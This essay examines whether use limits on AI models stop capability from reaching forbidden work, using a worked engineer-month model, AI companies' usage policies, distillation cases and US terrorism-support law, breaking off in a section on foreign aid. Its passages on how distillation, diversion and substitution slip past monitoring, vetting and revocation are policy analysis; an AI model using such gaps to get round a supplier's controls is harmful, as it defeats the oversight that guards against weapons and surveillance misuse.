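# Fungibility and Use-Restricted Access to AI Models: Whether Limits on Use Prevent Capability Transfer

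## What use-restricted access is and how benefits can escape its limits

Use-restricted access is access to an AI model, or to the chips that run one, on condition that the recipient uses it only for permitted purposes. AI companies attach such conditions to most of what they sell, and governments attach them to some exports. The aim is to spread the civilian uses of a technology without helping people build weapons, break into computers or spy on dissidents. An objection older than AI is that help is often fungible. Fungibility is the degree to which help given for one purpose frees the recipient's resources for another. A recipient who gets help with permitted work can move its own money, staff or computing power to forbidden work, so the condition restricts forbidden work less than it appears to.

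Suppose a firm has one department that writes payroll software and another that designs weapons. Its supplier lets the payroll department use an AI model, but not the weapons department, and the firm complies. The weapons department can still benefit, because if payroll software now takes half as many people, the firm can move some of the others to weapons design. The gain depends on how many people move and whether the weapons department was short of staff to begin with.

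Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, permits such an arrangement. It does not bar any industry as such from using the company's Claude models, so a weapons maker may be a customer if it does not use Claude for weapons.

### Three ways of restricting use

The simplest restriction is a contract term. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits designing, producing and testing weapons, as well as writing software that operates them, such as targeting and fire control. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from using the company's services to develop, procure or use weapons, and require its approval for any national-security, intelligence or law-enforcement purpose. Both companies make exceptions. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authority, and OpenAI approves particular partners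 for particular uses.

A contract term works through the threat of getting caught. Anthropic monitors use and can warn, slow down or cut off a customer it suspects of a breach. That threat is weak once the customer holds a copy of the model. Meta released its Llama models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without an account that Meta could suspend. Its terms forbade use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries", according to Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes*. By the time Meta made an exception for US agencies and contractors in November 2024, researchers had already found evidence that China had used Llama for defence, according to TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model*.

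Technical blocks act earlier, on the output itself. Anthropic runs real-time safeguards that can stop or limit certain answers in selected fields. But a request often looks the same whoever sends it, since a security team and an attacker both want to know where the software is weak. Developers therefore combine blocks with vetted access, which is fuller access for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic has one such programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI used the difference between contractual limits and technical blocks to promote its approach, and criticised other labs for relying mainly on usage policies in national-security work.

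A developer can also keep the model and release only a finished product. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of DeepMind, which released its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions of the structure of coronavirus proteins. Biologists could study those proteins, but at first they could not query the model about others. A narrow application is a less restrictive version of the same approach. Shevlane's examples include a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions and a Google service that recognises the faces of a fixed set of celebrities. A narrow product offers little opportunity for misuse, but it saves labour only on the task it was built for.

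All of these restrictions depend on the purpose of use. An identity-based restriction instead bans dealings with certain people, firms or countries, whatever the purpose. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred organisations more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in places where Anthropic does not sell, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. Its reasons included the risk that subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications that ultimately serve military and intelligence services, and the risk of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Governments impose such bans too. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a US directive of June 2026 against access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, led the company to suspend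 access for all customers.

An identity-based ban would take the model away from the two-department firm's payroll team as well, so the model would free no labour for the firm to move to other work. But the ban would also eliminate the whole civilian benefit, and it works only if the supplier can identify its customers.

### Two proposals that rely on limits

Shevlane, writing at the University of Oxford, set out the general case for giving people controlled access to models instead of publishing them. A trained model is both information and a tool, so someone who downloads the file can run the model, copy it, retrain it and pass it on. Publishing only part of the information does not solve the problem, because users then have either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything, including harm. Microsoft researchers, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT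 would produce offensive replies, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could not get any replies from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the full chatbot.

Structured access, Shevlane's name for the alternative, gives the user the tool without the information needed to rebuild it. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, through software or procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from removing the use controls or making an uncontrolled copy. Both work best when the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use, change the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane leaves legal licences aside but expects them to work alongside these controls.

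This design protects well against misuse of the model, but it does little to stop an engineer freed up by the model from being moved to another department, because that move is not a use of the model. More recent designs have the same gap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes matching the openness of AI systems to their risk. It would put the most capable systems behind hosted interfaces or structured access agreements, with identity checks, logging and revocation, so that someone is accountable for every instance of access. The supplier could log every payroll query and still not know how many people work in the weapons department.

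The second proposal concerns states. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers how the countries and companies that lead in AI could share its gains with the rest of the world. They could share the resources for building AI, such as computing power and data, or access to finished systems, or money. The paper suggests structured access as a way to limit the risks of sharing access. It also recommends sharing narrow applications in areas such as health and agriculture, which raise fewer concerns about military or criminal use. Dennis, Manning and colleagues are doubtful about a middle course of sharing advanced systems without the capabilities most relevant to national security, which they think could be hard to carry out and might bring limited benefits.

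Dennis and colleagues call cash "more fungible" than either resources or access, and they count this in its favour because recipients can spend it on what they need most. The comparison leaves out the money that a gift frees, which is what much of the objection is about, so it gives a donor worried about armies less reason to prefer access than it seems to. A government that replaces tax clerks with a chatbot can spend their salaries on artillery. When an outsider pays for something and the recipient then spends less of its own money on it, economists call the reduction displacement, and they have measured it in foreign aid. Access frees no money if the recipient was never going to pay for the permitted work. This may be true of many of the health and farming applications that Dennis and colleagues have in mind, because they would go to countries that could not otherwise afford them.

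### Four ways for a benefit to escape

People who doubt that use limits work often conflate four problems: diversion, fungibility, know-how transfer and availability from another supplier. A remedy for one may have no effect on the others.

Diversion occurs when the recipient breaches the condition by using the model itself for a forbidden purpose, as when a weapons engineer logs in through the payroll department's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including work on conventional weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, links the spying, weapons-software and distillation cases in Anthropic's report to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic drew on what it had seen when it revised its rules in October, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).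 These cases are evidence about enforcement, and better monitoring is a sensible response, but they don't support the fungibility objection, which concerns customers who keep the rules.

When resources are fungible, a recipient can use the model only for permitted work and still expand forbidden work, by moving the money or staff time it saves. The US Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument about support for terrorist groups' lawful activities. Monitoring the model cannot detect the transfer because every request is permitted. A supplier would have to inspect the recipient's accounts, give less help, or choose recipients with no forbidden work to expand.

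Know-how transfer happens when skills, methods, code or data gained in permitted use remain useful for forbidden work. A payroll programmer who learns from the model how to make a large system respond quickly can apply that skill to a missile project. Know-how lasts longer than freed labour, because if the supplier cuts off access, the payroll department needs its staff back, but they keep what they learned. Shevlane makes the same point about published information, which the giver cannot take back and the recipient can easily pass on. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train other models, so doing this without permission, known as unauthorised distillation, is diversion. But it also creates a lasting ability, as know-how transfer does. OpenAI says it worries that the new model can acquire the capabilities without the safeguards.

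The weapons department can also get its help from another supplier, without anything leaking from the restricted model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a second developer's model did about as well on expert hacking tasks as Mythos, an Anthropic model under restricted access. The paper accepts that restrictions gain time but argues that they do less to limit what attackers can do in the long run. Restrictions can prevent this kind of substitution only if suppliers agree on them or the restricted model has a lead that competitors cannot close.

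Availability also affects how to measure uplift, the increase in what an actor can do with a model. Anthropic's misuse report describes uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. That comparison suits investigating a single past incident. To judge a restriction, it is better to compare the model with the best alternative available to the actor, because the restriction doesn't stop the actor from buying the same capability from another supplier.

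### An illustration in engineer-months

A hypothetical example can show how much benefit reaches forbidden work through fungibility alone. Suppose the firm spends A engineer-months a year on weapons (forbidden work) and B on payroll software (permitted work). Access to a model makes engineers k times as productive. The permitted work then takes B/k engineer-months instead of B, which frees B(1 − 1/k). The firm moves a share r of the freed labour to the weapons department. One unit of weapons output is what an engineer produces in a month without AI.

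Under restricted access the newcomers work on weapons without the model, so each adds one month of output per month of work. The gain in forbidden work is

rB(1 − 1/k).

Under unrestricted access the same people move, and everyone in the weapons department, old hands included, works k times as fast. The gain is

k(A + rB(1 − 1/k)) − A.

Let A be 40, B be 60 and k be 2. The model frees 30 engineer-months, and the results depend on how many of those move to other work. The share withheld in the table is the fraction of the gain from unrestricted access that a recipient under use limits does not get.

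| Share of freed labour that moves (r) | Gain with limits | Gain without limits | Share withheld | Gain with limits, relative to the original 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 52 | 88% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 70 | 79% | 38% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 70% | 75% |

Even when every spare engineer moves, the limits withhold 70% of what unrestricted access would have given. This is no accident of the numbers. Multiplied out, the gain without limits is (k − 1)(A + rB), and the gain with limits is (k − 1)rB/k. Dividing the second by the first leaves

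(1/k) × rB/(A + rB).

The fraction on the right is never more than 1, so a recipient under limits gets at most 1/k of the unrestricted gain, and the limits withhold at least 1 − 1/k of it. This is because an engineer who moves to the weapons department does the work of one engineer under the limits and k engineers without them, while the engineers already there speed up only if the limits are removed.

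The floor rises with the model's power, from about 17% for a model that makes engineers 20% more productive to 90% for one that makes them ten times as productive. By this measure, limits are most useful on the most powerful models, which suppliers have the most reason to worry about.

The last column of the table is less comforting, because with r at 1 the weapons department has 75% more effective labour than before, and the firm has broken no rule. A supplier should judge restricted access by the share withheld if the alternative is unrestricted access, but by the absolute gain if the alternative is no access, since refusing access would have prevented the whole gain.

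The absolute gain depends heavily on how the firm divides its effort between weapons and civilian work. Under use limits, the gain can't exceed rB however good the model becomes, because the firm can move no more people than the payroll department had. With k still at 2 and r at 1, a conglomerate with 10 engineer-months on weapons and 90 on civilian work gains 45 engineer-months, more than four times its original weapons effort. An arms maker with 90 on weapons and 10 on civilian work looks like the more dangerous customer, but it gains only 5, or about 6%.

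The result also depends heavily on r, which the illustration takes as given and which cannot be determined from a usage policy. It will be high if the weapons department has more orders than it can fill and the payroll programmers can do the work, and low if the firm takes the saving as profit, lays people off or writes more payroll software.

### Where the illustration breaks down

These calculations assume that weapons work grows in proportion to the labour put into it. Often a shortage of some other input limits the work, so adding labour achieves little. Suppose the firm has one test range, which can handle at most 60 engineer-months of weapons work a year. With r at 1, labour moved from payroll is enough to fill the range, so restricted and unrestricted access both add 20 engineer-months. The share withheld is then zero, below the supposed floor of one half. If the range could handle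 only 40, it would already be full, and neither kind of access would add anything. A tight bottleneck can therefore make use limits look useless when there is little for them to withhold.

The weapons team may instead lack expertise that only the model can supply. If the payroll programmers know nothing about guidance systems, moving 30 of them to the team achieves very little. Without limits, the model might supply that expertise to the team directly. Limits then withhold nearly all of the model's benefit to the team, however freely the firm moves its staff. Dennis and colleagues similarly observe that a large supply of computing power is of limited use to a country without the people to exploit it.

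The illustration also treats payroll software and weapons as separate goods, although much civilian software ends up inside weapons. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* points out that US Navy warships and missile-warning satellites run on operating systems derived from Linux, and that AI-powered F-16s run on Kubernetes, an open-source tool for managing software that industry and the wider public maintain. If the time saved on payroll lets the payroll department build a general-purpose database it had no time to build before, the weapons department can copy it instead of spending 10 of its 40 engineer-months building one. The weapons department then gains 10 engineer-months without any engineers changing departments, although the formula gives a gain of zero when r is 0. If the firm had ordered the database for its weapons, it would probably have broken Anthropic's rule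 against developing weapons components. It is much harder to object to the same code when it was written for payroll and reused later. A limit on purpose can therefore hold back less when more of the weapons work consists of ordinary software.

The last assumption is that the firm has no other model it can use. Suppose the weapons department uses a rival supplier's unrestricted model, which makes engineers 1.8 times as productive, against 2 times for the restricted model. With r at 0.2 again, restricted access to the better model adds 1.2 engineer-months of weapons work compared with using the rival's model throughout the firm, and unrestricted access would add 10.4. The share withheld is still 88%, but the amount withheld has dropped from 46 engineer-months to 9.2. A supplier can rely on use limits only until the rival's model is as good, because after that there is nothing left to withhold.

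## US law against material support for terrorism

If an organisation both runs clinics and carries out bombings, helping the clinics counts as helping the bombers under a US federal statute, with few exceptions. The main challenge to the statute was *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against people who wanted to teach peaceful methods to an armed group. One of the Court's reasons was that help with lawful work frees resources for violence.

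### The ban and the people who challenged it

Congress passed the ban, section 2339B of title 18 of the US Code, in 1996. It covers anyone who knowingly gives "material support or resources" to a group that the Secretary of State has designated a foreign terrorist organisation. Material support means any property or service, including money, weapons, lodging, communications equipment, personnel, training and expert advice. At the time of the case, an offender faced up to 15 years in prison, or up to life if the support led to a death. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew of the designation or of the group's terrorism, but not that the defendant wanted to further the terrorism.

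Congress gave its reason in a formal finding that terrorist groups "are so tainted by their criminal conduct that any contribution" facilitates that conduct. The same act repealed an older law's exception for humanitarian aid to people not directly involved in terrorism.

In 1997 the Secretary of State designated 30 groups as foreign terrorist organizations. They included the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which sought a Kurdish state in south-eastern Turkey, and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), which sought a Tamil state in Sri Lanka. Both groups did political and humanitarian work, but they also killed many people. The State Department put the death toll of the PKK's insurgency at more than 22,000, and an LTTE truck bomb killed 100 people in Colombo in 1996.

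The plaintiffs were a human rights organisation called the Humanitarian Law Project, its president Ralph Fertig, a Tamil doctor and five Tamil non-profit groups. They wanted to teach PKK members to settle disputes through international law and petition the United Nations, and to campaign on behalf of Kurds and Tamils. They had also planned to help the LTTE claim aid after the 2004 tsunami, but dropped the plan after the group lost its war. They sued in 1998 without waiting to be prosecuted, so the judges had to predict what the PKK would do with the training.

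### Homes and bombs

Elena Kagan, then Solicitor General, defended the statute at the hearing by saying, "Hezbollah builds bombs. Hezbollah also builds homes" (U.S. Supreme Court, *Transcript Holder v HLP*, 2010). She said Congress had decided that anyone who helped with the homes also helped with the bombs, and she called this the entire theory behind the statute.

Chief Justice John Roberts raised the same point about labour. He asked whether a group that receives outside workers for its legal activities could take its own people off that work and "shift them to bomb making". The payroll programmers in the earlier illustration change tasks in the same way. David Cole, who argued for the plaintiffs, replied that it would depend on whether the help consisted of speech. The New York Times reported that Cole also conceded that the government might be able to ban gifts of money even for lawful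 activities. By then the two sides were arguing mainly about teaching and advice.

Justice Stephen Breyer asked whether any evidence showed that teaching a group to petition the UN would help it commit terrorist acts. Kagan pointed to Congress's findings on the fungibility of resources and the lack of "firewalls" inside these groups. Roberts then asked where the government had argued in writing that such help frees resources for terrorism, because its briefs seemed to him almost entirely about whether the law regulated speech or conduct. Kagan said the briefs did make the argument, and offered to "plead error" if the government had not stressed it enough.

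### The majority's reasoning

Roberts, writing for the majority, rejected the government's claim that the case involved only conduct. Whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they told the PKK, so the government had to meet a more demanding standard than it would for a ban on conduct. He then considered whether terrorist groups keep support for their lawful work separate from support for violence, which he called "an empirical question".

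His first answer was that support is fungible. Support is valuable by definition, he wrote, and it frees other resources that the group can put to violent ends. He added that support also lends a group legitimacy, which helps it survive, recruit and raise money. Legitimacy is a separate route from the four described earlier. Outsiders think better of the group because respectable people work with it, and this can happen even if the support frees no resources and transfers no skills.

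Roberts relied mainly on an affidavit by Kenneth McKune, a State Department official, as evidence that terrorist groups lack internal walls. McKune stated that these groups do not keep organisational firewalls that would stop their branches from sharing benefits, and that there was reason to believe they kept no real financial ones. Some had spent money raised for charity on arms and explosives. He also described a Kurdish refugee camp in northern Iraq that the UN refugee agency had to close after the PKK took control of it.

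Roberts also argued that American help for the PKK, even if meant for peaceful work, would anger Turkey, a NATO ally fighting the group, and so weaken cooperation against terrorism. This argument would hold even if help for the PKK's lawful activities did nothing to support its violent ones.

Finally, Roberts wrote that courts should defer to the factual conclusions of Congress and the executive on national security, though not to their reading of the Constitution, because courts lack those branches' expertise and secret briefings. He called the dissent's demand for specific evidence "a dangerous requirement", since the law aims to prevent attacks and information about secretive groups is hard to get.

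Roberts then applied this reasoning to the lessons, arguing that the PKK could open peace talks to buy time and rearm, or use its knowledge of international law to "threaten, manipulate, and disrupt". If it learned to petition the UN for relief, it might receive money that it could redirect to violence. Misusing negotiation or legal skills is a risk of know-how transfer, while redirecting relief money is closer to fundraising. None of these risks depends on the lessons saving the PKK money.

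### Breyer's dissent

Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, accepted that the government had a compelling interest in denying terrorists money and other fungible resources, but disputed that the plaintiffs' lessons were such a resource. He saw "no obvious way" that teaching the PKK to petition the UN would free anything for terrorism, and complained that the government had offered no empirical information showing that it would. McKune's affidavit referred to funds, financing and goods. A House committee report mentioned services, but Breyer took this to mean help such as computer programming.

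Breyer thought the legitimacy argument had no natural limit. Almost any speech on a group's behalf helps to legitimise it, and independent supporters probably do so more effectively than people working under its direction, yet the government said that independent advocacy was legal. During the Cold War, the Court had protected people who joined the Communist Party for its peaceful aims, although their membership presumably gave the party some legitimacy too. Roberts replied that Congress had set a limit by banning only support that people coordinate with a group or give under its direction. Breyer did not think this helped, because nobody can hold a class for a group without coordinating with it.

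Breyer was scathing about the majority's reliance on the risk of sham peace talks. He said that neither Congress nor the government had raised this risk, and that the majority's only evidence was a book which apparently reported that the PKK had once suspended its armed struggle and later resumed it. He also said the majority had misunderstood "relief", by which the plaintiffs meant recognition under the Geneva Conventions rather than money.

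Breyer would have sent the case back to the lower courts with a narrower reading of the statute. Under that reading, the government could punish pure speech or association only if the defendant intended to assist terrorism or knew that the support was significantly likely to do so. For cash, weapons, lodging and similar goods, prosecutors would normally need to prove only that the defendant had supplied them, because Breyer thought such help was inherently more likely to support the group's violence.

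### What both sides assumed about technical help

The dissent's comments on computer training matter more for AI than the argument about the UN. Breyer wrote that teaching political advocacy is not fungible "in the way that donations of money, food, or computer training are fungible". He later used computer programming as an example of a service that a group could divert to terrorism or that could free funding for it. So even the justices who took the narrowest view of fungibility treated technical instruction as fungible, like cash.

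The majority's rule applies even more clearly to technical help. The statute defines expert advice as advice derived from "scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge", and training as teaching "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". A person who taught the PKK to run a database for its schools would meet both definitions. The Court's disagreement over political speech therefore gives suppliers of technical help little reassurance.

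Breyer assumed this because he needed a contrast with advocacy, and he offered no evidence about computer training. The assumption seems sensible, because a violent wing also needs people who can secure a network or organise records, and someone trained to do this work for the schools can do it elsewhere. But how much the violent wing gains depends on whether it is short of the skill.

Hosting a model can give the supplier more control than training does. A trainee keeps the skill when the group reassigns him, but a clerk transferred out of a school office loses the model if the supplier can restrict access to that office. None of the justices had reason to consider this difference, because they were comparing training with money and goods.

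### The evidence of substitution

The Court relied on congressional findings, the McKune affidavit, and some books and briefs on terrorist groups. Much of this evidence describes diversion: charity money spent on weapons, charitable fronts that hid violent work, and a refugee camp that became a base. These examples are good reasons to doubt a terrorist group's promises, but they do not measure how much of its own money a group shifts to other uses when an outsider pays for its lawful work and the group spends the gift as promised.

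The opinions contain little more than assertion on that question. McKune's affidavit stated that even gifts spent on charity had freed other funds for violence, but the passages the justices quoted give no amounts. The House committee report went further, stating that outside help frees "an equal sum" for terrorism. That is true only if the group would otherwise have paid the whole cost itself.

Free lessons in human rights law would have released money for the PKK only if it was paying for such instruction or would otherwise have done so. Nothing in either opinion suggests that it was or would have. Without that spending, the lessons could at most have freed the time of any members already doing similar work. Roberts answered Breyer in a footnote that help for lawful activities makes it easier for a group to attract funds and goods. That may be true, but it shifts the argument from substitution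 to fundraising.

The lack of firewalls is also weak evidence of substitution. A firewall between accounts can keep a group from spending a school donation on rifles, but the group's leaders can still cut their own contribution to the school. To prevent this, a donor would need a commitment that the group will maintain its own spending, and a way to check that it does. The Court's evidence suggests that such a commitment from the PKK would be worthless, but it doesn't show how often the leaders of any group cut their spending in response to donations.

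Because the Court deferred to the government, it could decide *Holder* without settling how much spending is displaced. Roberts wrote that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before courts give weight to its conclusions. That is a defensible rule about who should bear the risk of error when an error could lead to a bombing. It also means that the plaintiffs would probably have lost whether groups like the PKK displaced a tenth of their spending or nine-tenths. *Holder* is therefore good authority that Congress may act on the fungibility objection, but weak evidence that the objection is correct. Estimating displacement requires budget records like those economists have used to study foreign aid.

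### Criticism and defence of the ruling

Much of the criticism of *Holder* concerns speech. Heins (2013), in *Political Speech in the 21st Century*, discusses the ruling alongside the Communist Party cases, which Roberts had distinguished because they dealt with membership rather than support. Douek (2025), in *The Long Online Shadow of Material Support Laws*, objects to the assumption, found in both *Holder* and later debates about terrorist content online, that harmful speech connected with terrorist groups is easy to tell from all other speech. People who assume this also tend to think that removing such content does little collateral harm. A developer who programs a model to refuse requests connected with a banned group has to make the same distinction.

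The Carter Center and several human rights groups told the Court that the ban would cripple their work, including peacemaking. To monitor elections in Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, the center had to meet with Hezbollah and Hamas, which were taking part in them.

A group of scholars, lawyers and former officials with experience of terrorism filed a brief supporting the government. An appeals court judge had given the fullest defence of the substitution argument two years before *Holder*, in a case about money.

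### Donations to Hamas

In 1996 two gunmen killed David Boim, a teenager with American and Israeli citizenship, at a bus stop near Jerusalem. His parents sued several American organisations and one individual, accusing them of funding Hamas. They relied on a civil statute that lets US victims of international terrorism recover three times their losses. A jury set the damages at $52 million before tripling. Most of the defendants said they had supported only Hamas's health, education and welfare work.

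Posner (2008) wrote for a majority of the full Seventh Circuit in *Boim v. Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development* that earmarking a gift for peaceful work is no defence for a donor who knows that the recipient engages in terrorism. In his example, Hamas budgets $2 million each for terrorism and social services, and a donor gives $100,000 for the services. Hamas can spend the gift as promised and move $100,000 of its own money from services to terrorism. Posner also argued that, apart from fungibility, welfare work directly strengthens the violence, because payments to the families of dead, wounded and captured fighters discourage defection and services make Hamas more popular. He cited research on armed groups that provide services.

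In Posner's example, the terrorism budget rises by 5%, to $2.1 million, if Hamas moves the full amount. If it moves nothing, that budget stays the same and the services get more money. Posner wrote that there is "nothing to prevent" the transfer, which is true but doesn't establish how much Hamas would move. If it moves the full amount, the earmark makes no difference, since an unrestricted $100,000 could also have raised the terrorism budget by at most $100,000. Cash is the worst case for use limits in this respect because it keeps its full value when moved, whereas the engineers in the earlier illustration had to leave the model behind.

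Posner did not require the Boims to trace any gift to the shooting. He imagined a hundred people who each knowingly give $1,000 to a terrorist group that later kills an American. No single gift pays for the killing, but together they raise the risk of it, so each donor is liable. He compared this with older cases, including one in which a schoolboy had to pay damages for handing erasers back to classmates who were throwing them, although nobody could show that he had handled the one that injured a girl's eye. Courts relax the rules on causation in such cases because the victim would otherwise have no remedy. That reason for compensating victims does not answer the factual question about Hamas's budget.

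Judge Ilana Rovner objected that the majority had declared causation as a matter of law. She had written the 2007 panel decision that the full court overturned. In that decision, the Center for Effective Government reported, she called belief, assumption and speculation "no substitutes for evidence". She did not ask the Boims to link a particular donation to the murder. An expert on Hamas's finances could have testified about whether gifts to its charities increased its terrorism, and the defendants could have challenged that testimony.

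Rovner accepted that the case would be easy if the donors had paid into a central fund that covered all of Hamas's expenses. But much of the money apparently went to local charity committees and a hospital that Hamas controlled. The difference matters because a gift to the hospital could displace Hamas's own spending, and so free its money, only if Hamas had been paying the hospital's bills. If outside donations had always covered them, Hamas had no contribution to withdraw.

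The court upheld the judgment against two of the organisations. It ordered further proceedings against the Holy Land Foundation and cleared the individual defendant, who had been in Israeli custody from before the relevant criminal law took effect until after the murder.

### Where the law accepts some leakage

Section 2339B exempts medicine and religious materials. Fungibility can't explain the exemption for medicine, because a group that receives free antibiotics can spend what it saves on rifles, just as it can when it receives free food. Roberts described the exemptions as part of a "careful balancing of interests". On that view, Congress may allow aid that frees up money for violence if it values the aid enough. An AI developer could defend access for hospitals in the same way, without claiming that the access contributes nothing to prohibited uses.

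Posner also wrote that the Red Cross or Doctors Without Borders would not be liable for treating wounded Hamas fighters, because they would be helping individual patients and not the group. Rovner replied that "patching up an injured terrorist enables him to strike again", and that a person who bought an X-ray machine for a Hamas hospital would still be liable. Her objection is hard to answer if the test is how much the help adds to violence. Posner's distinction makes more sense as a judgement about doctors' duty to their patients.

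The law's other main limit is that it does not cover independent activity. Americans may praise the PKK, campaign for its goals and even join it, as long as they do not provide it with a service or work under its direction. Because this limit depends on a person's relationship with the group, it can permit activity that benefits the group greatly. For example, a popular campaigner who has never spoken to the PKK may bring it more recruits than a class in international law would.

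Whether training teaches a specific skill or general knowledge is also a poor guide to how much a group gains from it. Sotomayor suggested at the hearing that the statute would ban harmonica lessons. Kagan answered that few people were trying to teach al-Qaeda the harmonica, but Justice Antonin Scalia joked that a terrorist harmonica quartet might tour the country and make a lot of money. Nearly any skill can raise money for a group that is free to spend it as it likes. In practice, the government had mostly prosecuted more obvious kinds of support. Ginsburg said she understood that the roughly 150 prosecutions so far had been for supplying weapons and other equipment, and Kagan agreed that the plaintiffs' case was not typical.

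### Services open to everyone

In 2016 Congress expanded the civil law so that victims could also sue those who aid and abet terrorism. *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2023, arose from an attack on behalf of Islamic State (ISIS) that killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on New Year's Day 2017. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Twitter v. Taamneh*, an American family argued that social media companies had aided the attack by hosting ISIS content and recommending it to users. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because it concluded that Twitter had failed to take meaningful steps to keep ISIS off its platform.

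The Supreme Court ruled for the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that helping an "enterprise" in general is not enough, as quoted in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. The defendant must have knowingly given substantial assistance to someone in committing the terrorist act itself. Thomas found creating a platform no more culpable than creating email or mobile phones, as Lawfare reported, and treated the recommendation algorithms as part of the platform's infrastructure. He thought the family's account described the companies as bystanders.

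The Biden administration sided with Twitter, arguing that the civil law does not cover "generalized aid" to a terrorist group with no causal link to the attack (Claims Journal, 2023). Kagan's argument about homes and bombs had condemned this kind of help, but the two positions are compatible. As Posner noted in *Boim*, prosecutors under the criminal ban need not prove that the support led to any attack, whereas someone suing for damages normally has to connect the defendant with an injury. *Taamneh* did not weaken the criminal ban, but it is in some tension with *Boim*, where donors had to pay damages without proof that their money had helped the gunmen. Those donors had chosen to support Hamas, however, while Twitter had offered ISIS the same accounts as anyone else.

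Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in a short separate opinion that other allegations and records could lead to different conclusions (Howe, 2023, *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*). *SCOTUS Rejects Claims That Twitter, Google, and Others Aided and Abetted*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists questions for companies to ask after the ruling, including whether they tailor a service to particular customers or treat all customers in much the same way, and whether they could be considered to know of a customer's terrorist scheme.

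These questions give AI developers a reason not to vet their customers. A developer that sells one chatbot to everybody resembles Twitter, but one that runs vetted access learns who its customers are and what they plan to do, and it may adapt the model to their work. If such a customer turned out to be a front for terrorists, the developer would probably find it harder to argue that it was a bystander, even though vetting had made it less likely to serve such a customer.

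### The legal case for banning recipients

Section 2339B is an identity-based restriction, and its wording can fairly easily be read to cover AI. A developer that knowingly gave the PKK an account would probably be providing a "service", even if the PKK used the model only to translate petitions to the UN. This is an inference from the statute and *Holder*, since none of the three cases, *Holder*, *Boim* and *Taamneh*, involved a company that sold access to an AI model.

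The argument for banning a recipient outright is strongest when the supplier cannot learn what happens inside the organisation, the organisation has a record of abusing charitable help, and a small increase in its capacity could lead to many deaths. The PKK and Hamas met these conditions. The number of banned groups was also limited, and each could challenge its designation in court. An ordinary company with audited accounts and a small defence division meets few of these conditions, so *Holder* gives little reason to refuse it a model for payroll. The US order of June 2026 on foreign nationals' access to AI models also restricted people by identity, but it used nationality rather than a list of violent groups.

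Bans of this kind harm people who never chose the banned group. Arulanantham, a lawyer who did relief work in Sri Lanka after the tsunami, saw that humanitarian organisations could not help many victims because those victims lived in territory the LTTE controlled.

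## Foreign aid earmarked for health, education and roads

The judges in *Holder* and *Boim* disagreed about how much of its own money a group moves to violence when outsiders pay for its lawful work, and none of them had figures. Economists have studied the same question about governments since the 1970s by comparing the aid a country receives for a purpose such as health with what its government then spends on that purpose. Their estimates of how much of the aid replaces the government's own spending range from almost none to almost all. Much of the disagreement arises because many studies treated aid that never passed through the recipient's treasury as if the government had received it and cut its own spending.

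### When an earmarked gift works like cash

Suppose a government spends 100 units of its own money on health, and a donor gives it another 30 on condition that it spends the gift on health. As in Posner's example of Hamas, the government can meet the condition and move 30 of its own money elsewhere, so the gift works like unrestricted cash. The government can't fully offset a gift larger than its own health budget. If the donor gives 150, the government can move at most 100, so health spending rises by at least 50.

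The government may not want to withdraw the full 30, because a richer government usually spends a little more on everything. If it puts a tenth of any new revenue into health, it will want total health spending of 103, so it withdraws 27. Displacement is then 90% of the gift. The condition has made no difference, since 30 in cash would also have raised health spending by 3.

Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998), in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, turned this reasoning into a formula. Let φ be the fraction of the aid that the government can treat as unrestricted revenue, and let β be the fraction of unrestricted revenue that it spends on health. An extra dollar of health aid then raises health spending by

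1 − φ + βφ.

The term 1 − φ is the part of the dollar that must be spent on health, and βφ is what the government chooses to spend on health from the part it controls. If β is 0.1, health spending rises by a full dollar when φ is 0 and by 10 cents when φ is 1 (fully fungible aid).

A donor could in principle reduce φ to 0 by requiring the government to keep spending its original 100 and add the gift. Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu thought this very hard to enforce. Revenue in poor countries fluctuates so much that last year's health budget is an unreliable guide to what the government would have spent this year. A country may also have several donors who don't coordinate, and some aid never appears in its budget.

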